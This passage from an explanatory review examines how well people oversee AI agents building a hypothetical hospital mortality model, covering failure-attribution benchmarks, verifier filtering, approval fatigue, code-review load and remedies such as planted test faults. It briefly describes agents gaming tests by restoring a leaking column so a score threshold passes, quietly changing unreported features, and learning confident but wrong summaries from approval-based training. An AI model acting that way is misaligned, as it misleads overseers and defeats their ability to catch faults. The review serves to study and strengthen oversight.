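Newer models do much better. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 turn each log into a graph of how earlier outputs affected later ones, then search it backwards from the failure. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the model didn't know the right answer to the original task.

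| Method | Short logs, agent | Short logs, step | Long logs, agent | Long logs, step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4o, whole log | 51.1 | 13.5 | 53.4 | 3.5 |
| Opus 5, whole log | 67.2 | 46.4 | 50.0 | 22.4 |
| Opus 5, graph | 71.2 | 55.2 | 63.8 | 29.3 |

On short logs, most of the improvement in finding the step with the error came with the newer model, and the graph added about nine points. The graph method came within three steps of the error in 84% of short logs, but these logs have only about nine steps, so that window covers most of each log.

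*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) reports the latest results for simple prompting. GPT-5.6 Terra found the step that caused the failure in 52.4% of short logs, and Opus 4.8 found it in 39.3% of long ones. The percentages are consistent with a test set of only 28 long logs, so 39.3% would be 11 logs. Even the best current methods miss the step in nearly half of the short logs and well over half of the long ones.

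Part of the difficulty is that the logs in Who&When mostly record what each agent wrote, not what it received. For *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failures with complete records. An automatic method given these records and the correct answer to the task identified the agent at fault in 65.9% of cases and the faulty step in 30.3%. Without the agents' inputs and the description of the system, accuracy fell to 54% for the agent and 17% for the step. Rerunning the system from suspected steps raised accuracy for the step to 33.3%. The hospital should therefore save the instructions that each agent received.

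The two benchmarks can also attribute the same failure to different agents. If the data agent keeps *dx_3* and a verifier passes it, the data agent is responsible under Who&When's definition because it made the earliest decisive mistake. Chen, Wang and colleagues would hold the verifier responsible, because the run could still have been saved at that step. A hospital that wants to prevent the next failure should probably examine both agents.

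All these methods require someone to know already that a run has failed, as *CatchBench* (2026) points out about such benchmarks. If a mortality model has an excellent score, nobody has a reason to start the search. Attribution becomes useful later, for instance after a trial on the ward shows that *dx_3* is empty for new patients. It can also help identify which agent causes the most failures across many runs. Zhang and colleagues found that all three of their methods did this correctly, although they were often wrong about single runs. The hospital could use such a count to decide which agent's work needs human review.

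### What the filter leaves for the doctor

Suppose a verifier with the detection rates from the planted-fault experiment checks the 1,000 decisions described earlier, 50 of them faulty. It flags 140, including 45 of the faulty ones. At five minutes per decision, the doctor spends under 12 hours on reviews instead of 83, so she has time to examine each case properly. About a third of the cases she sees contain a real fault, compared with one in 20 without the verifier.

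The doctor never sees the other 860 decisions, five of which are faulty. The type of fault matters more than the number. If the verifier misses faults whose descriptions look ordinary, it will approve *dx_3* in every run, and her knowledge of hospital records won't help because she never sees the column.

She could check a random sample of the decisions that passed, but a small sample can miss many faults. If she reviews 50 of the 860 and finds no faults, the fault rate could still be as high as about 6%, or roughly 50 missed faults. The sample would be more useful if it favoured decisions that affect every later step, such as which patients to include and which columns to allow.

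The hospital may also use the doctor's verdicts to adjust the verifier. When she dismisses a flag, her verdict helps reduce false alarms. But if she reviews only flagged decisions, her verdicts provide no information about the faults the verifier missed, so over the months it could raise fewer flags without getting better at finding the faults it misses.

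## Does human review stay effective as more is automated?

A verifier that flags 140 decisions helps only if the doctor examines the last one as carefully as the first and can still recognise a fault after agents have built every model for a year. Research on automation gives reasons to doubt both, although much of it concerns work very unlike a machine-learning pipeline.

### The irony of automation

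Mitchell and colleagues base much of their position paper on an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. A machine takes over the routine work and leaves people the rare cases it can't handle. Because people no longer do the routine work, their skills fade and they lose track of the process. When the machine fails, they need more skill and awareness than usual but have less of both. A more reliable machine makes this worse because it gives people even less practice.

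At the hospital, skill would fade more slowly than awareness of what the agents are doing. An analyst who hasn't merged a table for two years may forget to compare the sites' death rates. Even a skilled analyst who takes over a run at midnight may not know that the data agent dropped 4,000 patients two hours earlier.

Reviewers can also lose attention after many requests for approval, which is called approval fatigue. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion even when it is wrong, can affect the first decision of the day. A break might cure a doctor's fatigue, but she could still accept *dx_3* afterward because the agent recommended it. People are also more likely to agree with a system's answer if they see it before forming their own, which psychologists call anchoring.

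Most of the evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite for these effects comes from other fields. It includes experiments with people who supervise automated systems, an observational study of endoscopists who had worked with AI, and recordings of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Direct evidence about AI agents is newer and mostly from programming. Programming agents write and run code, as the hospital's agents do, but their mistakes more often cause a visible failure.

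### How experienced developers oversee agents

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Thirteen had programmed for at least seven years, and 12 used agents every day. The sample included 12 developers from Microsoft, where the researchers also worked, because developers elsewhere were reluctant to discuss confidential work. The researchers identified four forms of oversight. The last column of the table gives invented equivalents at the hospital.

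| Form | What developers did | At the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Control beforehand | Wrote standing instructions and listed forbidden actions | Delete discharge columns from the agents' copy of the data |
| Joint planning | Drafted the plan with the agent and split the task into small pieces | Agree on the patients and the split before any code exists |
| Monitoring | Glanced at the log or noticed that a run was taking too long | Watch which tables the data agent merges |
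| Later review | Read the changed code and looked at test results | Check the feature list and the final test |

The researchers acknowledge that the order of the categories partly reflects their questions, because they asked what people did before, during and after a run.

Developers rarely monitored agents in real time. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest this was because the developers gave agents small tasks that finished quickly, so checking the output was enough. A pipeline that runs all night is a much larger task, and by morning hundreds of later choices may depend on a bad merge.

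The developers discussed later review more than any other form of oversight, and they found it hard. They understood the agents' code less well than their own, and one spent a long time working out how to change a font size. An agent asked to fix one fault might also alter something else, so the developer had to read everything again after each correction. The hospital's doctor would have the same problem if the agents removed *dx_3* and also rebuilt other features without reporting it.

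To cope, the developers took four shortcuts. They read the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. They treated passed tests as proof that the code was correct. They skimmed outputs and summaries for anything odd. And when they didn't know the subject, they trusted the agent. One developer did this with a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier. Another gave two agents the same prompt and felt safer when they agreed, although different models often make the same mistakes.

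Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, since nobody can read everything an agent produces. Seventeen interviews can't show how common the shortcuts are or how many faults reviewers miss because of them. But the interviewees were experienced and worked at well-resourced companies, and a doctor with ten minutes between patients is unlikely to be more thorough.

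### Why passed tests prove less about a trained model

A test of ordinary code compares its output with a known correct answer. If a function calculates a patient's age at admission, a programmer can check that it returns 76 for someone born on 1 March 1950 and admitted on 1 March 2026. Passing this test doesn't prove that the function handles every date, but passing a dozen well-chosen tests is good evidence.

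A mortality model's prediction for a single patient can't be checked against a known correct answer. A patient given a 9% risk may survive whether or not that figure was right. Tests of a trained model therefore tend to check that it runs, that its outputs are between 0 and 1, and that its average score exceeds some threshold. A model that uses *dx_3* passes all three checks.

A minimum score can even favor the faulty model. Suppose the hospital requires an AUPRC of at least 0.25. The model scores 0.29 with *dx_3* and passes, but scores 0.17 without it and fails. A reviewer who relied on the test would accept the faulty model and reject the repaired one, and an agent told to make all the tests pass would have a reason to put the column back. In ordinary software, by contrast, fixing a fault seldom makes a well-written test fail.

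One of the developers argued that people could ignore the code altogether if they reviewed the tests and took full responsibility for them. The hospital could partly do this by adding a verifier's fixed rules, such as those on shared patients and times of entry, to the tests. These rules check for the actual faults, but only those somebody has anticipated.

### What approval rates reveal

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

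Many users have stopped answering some or all of the requests. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let certain shell commands run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses all requests. In the terms used for the hospital, these users have moved from "in the loop" to "on the loop", or "out of the loop" if they don't watch.

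Even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly every request if nearly all were safe, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove inattention. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them dangerous. A careful reviewer rejects those ten and 20 others that she doesn't want, while a careless one rejects 30 at random and stops, on average, 0.3 of the dangerous ones. Both approve 97%, so telling them apart requires knowing which requests were dangerous.

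Anthropic ran a test with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, each tester saw a permission request showing a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

These results are the most direct evidence of approval fatigue with AI agents, but the test could have understated how well people review commands. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so a dangerous command couldn't harm anything of theirs. Anthropic was also arguing for its automated check, which it announced as the new default in the same article. The fall from 17% to 5% might partly reflect who reached 50 requests, since people who click quickly get there sooner. Anthropic also doesn't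 report whether the timing of the dangerous command was random.

Fatigue also can't explain most of the misses. Even early in a session, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. They may have trusted the agent, failed to understand the command or cared little about a test environment, and a shorter session would not solve any of these problems.

Human review added almost nothing as a second line of defence in this test. People caught only six commands that the automated check had let through, and 110 got past both. If both had reviewed every command, together they would have stopped 943, compared with 937 for the check alone. But a program can recognise these commands as dangerous from their text, which isn't true of *dx_3*. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

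Users pay more attention to some questions than to others. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, compared with 3% of permission requests. Users may reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach, but the 39% figure is still evidence against the idea that people who use agents approve whatever they see. Users see a plan before the work begins, and it covers many steps and concerns their own goals, whereas a permission request interrupts the work over a single command.

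Experience changes how people supervise agents as well as how much. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports further figures from Anthropic showing that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with about 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as experienced users switching from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong.

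That interpretation is plausible, but the figures don't establish it. People who reach 750 sessions may have differed from the others from the start, and they may give the agent longer tasks with more occasions to interrupt. Users also need a visible sign of trouble to know when to interrupt. Experienced users can stop an agent that is deleting the wrong folder, but a run that trains on *dx_3* appears to be going well.

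### When output doubles

A company can also lose human review without anyone becoming less careful. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double output, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the product. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

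| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that people approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level. AI probably didn't cause all of this increase, and the researchers' main estimate is that it raised an individual developer's output by a factor of 1.46. The number of active developers also grew, so total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level. The number of people reviewing them grew by half, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

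People reviewed more pull requests by the end, but a smaller percentage of the total. For every 100 pull requests before, there were 310 at the end. The number with a written human comment rose from about 39 to 65, while the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to 99. Each person's careful attention stayed about constant as the work grew. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout and approved roughly twice as many without comment.

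Part of the fall in human review was company policy, because towards the end of the study the company sent some changes through AI review and automatic approval. When people did review changes marked as AI-written, those changes took about 20% longer to go from first review to merging than comparable changes, and reviewers left slightly more comments. This suggests that reviewers still cared about AI-written code, though the marked changes may have been harder in ways that the researchers couldn't measure.

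The study found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that reversed an earlier one fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss defects nobody has noticed yet and code that has become harder to maintain. This warning would apply even more strongly to the hospital, because nobody reverses a change that has raised the model's score.

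Findings from open-source projects are similar but need careful interpretation. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79% of merged pull requests that people wrote with AI received no review or comment from anyone but the author. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the projects of 224 organisations working on AI and found that people typically reviewed AI-written changes less often, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when results were weighted by contributor, so it may reflect a few very active contributors rather than a general tendency to review AI-written code less.

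Automated review doesn't necessarily reduce the workload of the remaining human reviewers. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) draws on a survey and on interviews with 24 developers who had heavy review loads. Survey respondents who used AI review were no less likely than other respondents to have trouble keeping up. The tools may not help much, or the most overloaded people may be more likely to adopt them.

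### Thirty hours of review in a six-hour day

Suppose that the hospital belongs to a group whose agents make 30 runs a day for different wards, and that each run contains 12 decisions worth a person's judgement. At five minutes per decision, the reviews take

$$30 \times 12 \times 5 = 1{,}800 \text{ minutes} = 30 \text{ hours}$$

A reviewer with six hours a day can examine 72 of the 360 decisions, or 20%. If the number of runs doubles, she can examine only 10% with the same care.

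She could review all 360 decisions for one minute each. Suppose 18 are faulty and a five-minute review finds half of the faults it covers. If she gives 72 randomly chosen decisions five minutes each, she finds an average of 1.8 faults a day. One-minute reviews of all the decisions would find more only if they caught over 10% of the faults. The testers in Anthropic's study were above that level early in a session and below it after 50 requests. Their task was too different to apply the same percentages here, but their results show why the hospital can't assume that reviewing every decision quickly is safer than reviewing a fifth of them carefully.

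The hospital's records would show that a person had approved 100% of decisions with one-minute reviews, but 20% with careful reviews. A manager who judged oversight by this figure would favour the quick reviews even if they found fewer faults.

### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the design of current agents makes all this worse, and that "oversight degrades the overseer". A user has to pursue her own goal, follow a rapid stream of plans and tool calls, and judge each request as an expert would, all while practising the underlying work less.

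They also describe a feedback loop that arises because developers often treat a user's approval as a sign of success and train later models on it. If a tired doctor approves short, confident summaries more readily than summaries that admit a gap, training could favour the confident ones. Later models might then replace an entry such as "time of entry unknown" with "diagnosis on arrival", which is easier to approve but wrong.

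The proposed remedies fall into six groups. Friction makes the reviewer think before she approves. Better decision design reserves her attention for choices that need it. Monitoring measures how well she reviews, and training maintains her skills. Scheduling limits how long she works at a stretch. Role design ensures she has the expertise and doesn't benefit from approving. Role design would rule out a common arrangement at the hospital, in which the person who asked for the mortality model also signs it off.

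There is some direct evidence from agents, mainly Anthropic's test, that attention declines during a long series of approvals. The claim that months of working with agents erode a reviewer's skill has almost no direct evidence. It relies on evidence from endoscopy, essay writing and older automation, along with first-hand accounts that include a blog post and an anonymous Reddit post. Reduced brain connectivity while writing an essay with a language model doesn't show that a person later becomes worse at finding faults. The interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues support the claim that reviewers take shortcuts, but they didn't follow anyone over time, and Samir Passi is an author of both papers. The feedback loop is a hypothesis, and Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential".

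The data from He and colleagues support a simpler explanation for part of the problem. The median reviewer wrote as many comments as before, so the share of work reviewed could fall as the amount of work grew, even if reviewers stayed as skilled and attentive. If the hospital's reviewer is short of time, sending her fewer decisions will help more than training her to concentrate.

Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections, one of which is that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine returns a document for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The rise in interruptions among experienced Claude Code users suggests at least some adaptation. But people need feedback to adapt, and a doctor who approves a leaking model may not learn about the leak for months, if ever.

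Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Those who doubt that human review stays effective agree that both are necessary, but point out that a tired reviewer may not read them and that an explanation can bias her judgement. In the study of MUSE, users' confidence rose more than their accuracy, which is consistent with this worry.

The last objection is that well-aligned agents, which reliably do what people want, won't need supervision. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated such agents, and that training on users' approval can reward agreeable answers over sound ones. In the hospital's case, even an agent with perfect intentions would lack knowledge that nobody has recorded, which is a reason to consult the people who have it, though not to ask them to approve every step.

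### How well the remedies are supported

The load example most directly supports having **fewer stops**. If the reviewer judges only two decisions per run, such as the permitted columns and the split, 30 runs take her five hours, which fits into her day. Reusing the coding staff's saved answers frees more time. The cost rule for stops helps identify which two decisions to keep.

Three findings indirectly support having fewer stops for human review: testers caught fewer dangerous commands after many requests, users reject plans far more often than single commands, and reviewers at the software company didn't comment on more changes when their load doubled. None of these studies randomly assigned people to few or many stops and counted the faults they found. The testers' poor results early in a session also suggest that fewer stops won't be enough if reviewers still see only a command or "212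 features ready" at each one.

**Judging before seeing the agent's answer** is meant to prevent anchoring. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which interventions that made people think for themselves reduced their reliance on wrong AI advice. They add that people may dislike such systems. The experiment was about AI-assisted decisions, so its results may not apply to reviewing the work of agents that run for hours.

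Asking reviewers for their own answers before they see the agents' answers suits the choice of features unusually well. The hospital can send the coding staff a list of column names and ask when each one gets its value, without revealing which columns the agents want to keep. A program can then compare the staff's answers with the agents' choices. The method is impractical for a whole pipeline, because designing one before seeing the agents' version would take the doctor far too long. It also doesn't help if she doesn't know when staff assign *dx_3*, since she would only be guessing.

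**Planted test faults** measure the share of faults that a reviewer finds, which an approval rate can't. Airports test screeners this way by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of luggage. Anthropic's study did much the same with permission requests, changing only the text on the screen so that nothing dangerous ran. The hospital could likewise add a discharge column to the list that the doctor reviews, but not to the data.

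Measuring the detection rate precisely takes a long time. If the doctor finds five of ten planted faults, her true detection rate could be from about 19% to 81%, at 95% confidence. If she finds 50 of 100, the range narrows to about 40% to 60%, but planting 100 faults at two a week takes about a year. Reviewers may also find planted faults easier to spot than real ones, so the measured rate may be too high.

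The evidence that planted faults measure attention is stronger than the evidence that they improve it. Knowing that some faults are planted might keep the doctor alert, but it might also teach her to look for the kinds of fault that managers like to plant. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance and that managers could use the results against the reviewers. A doctor who fears a bad score may reject sound columns to be safe.

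Other occupations have long used **rotation and breaks**. Mitchell and colleagues cite experiments on rest and vigilance, and the legal limits on pilots' duty hours. The decline in Anthropic's test is consistent with reviewers getting tired, but no reviewer in that test returned after a break, so it can't show that rest restores their attention.

Rotation also works only among people with the right knowledge. Two members of the coding staff could each check columns for three hours instead of one checking them for six. A rested data scientist who took over from them would be more attentive but would not know when *dx_3* gets its value. At a small hospital, only one or two people may know this, so recording it would be more useful than drawing up a rota.

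**Practice without automation** is the remedy for Bainbridge's main concern, the loss of skill. Once a quarter, an analyst could build a mortality model by hand, merging the tables and splitting the patients herself. She would keep her skills and might ask about a laboratory column that the agents have used for months. If she finds a fault that the usual reviews missed, the hospital also learns what those reviews can miss.

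Unassisted practice has the least direct support. The endoscopy study suggests that skills may decline after people work with AI, but the study was observational, so something else that changed at the same time could explain the decline. Even if AI use did cause the decline, the study doesn't show how much unassisted practice would prevent it. The exercise might also take the analyst a week, which is more time than planting faults would take over a year. A hospital that can't spare the time could have her rebuild only the data table and compare it with the agents' version, since many of the faults that produce no error message arise there.
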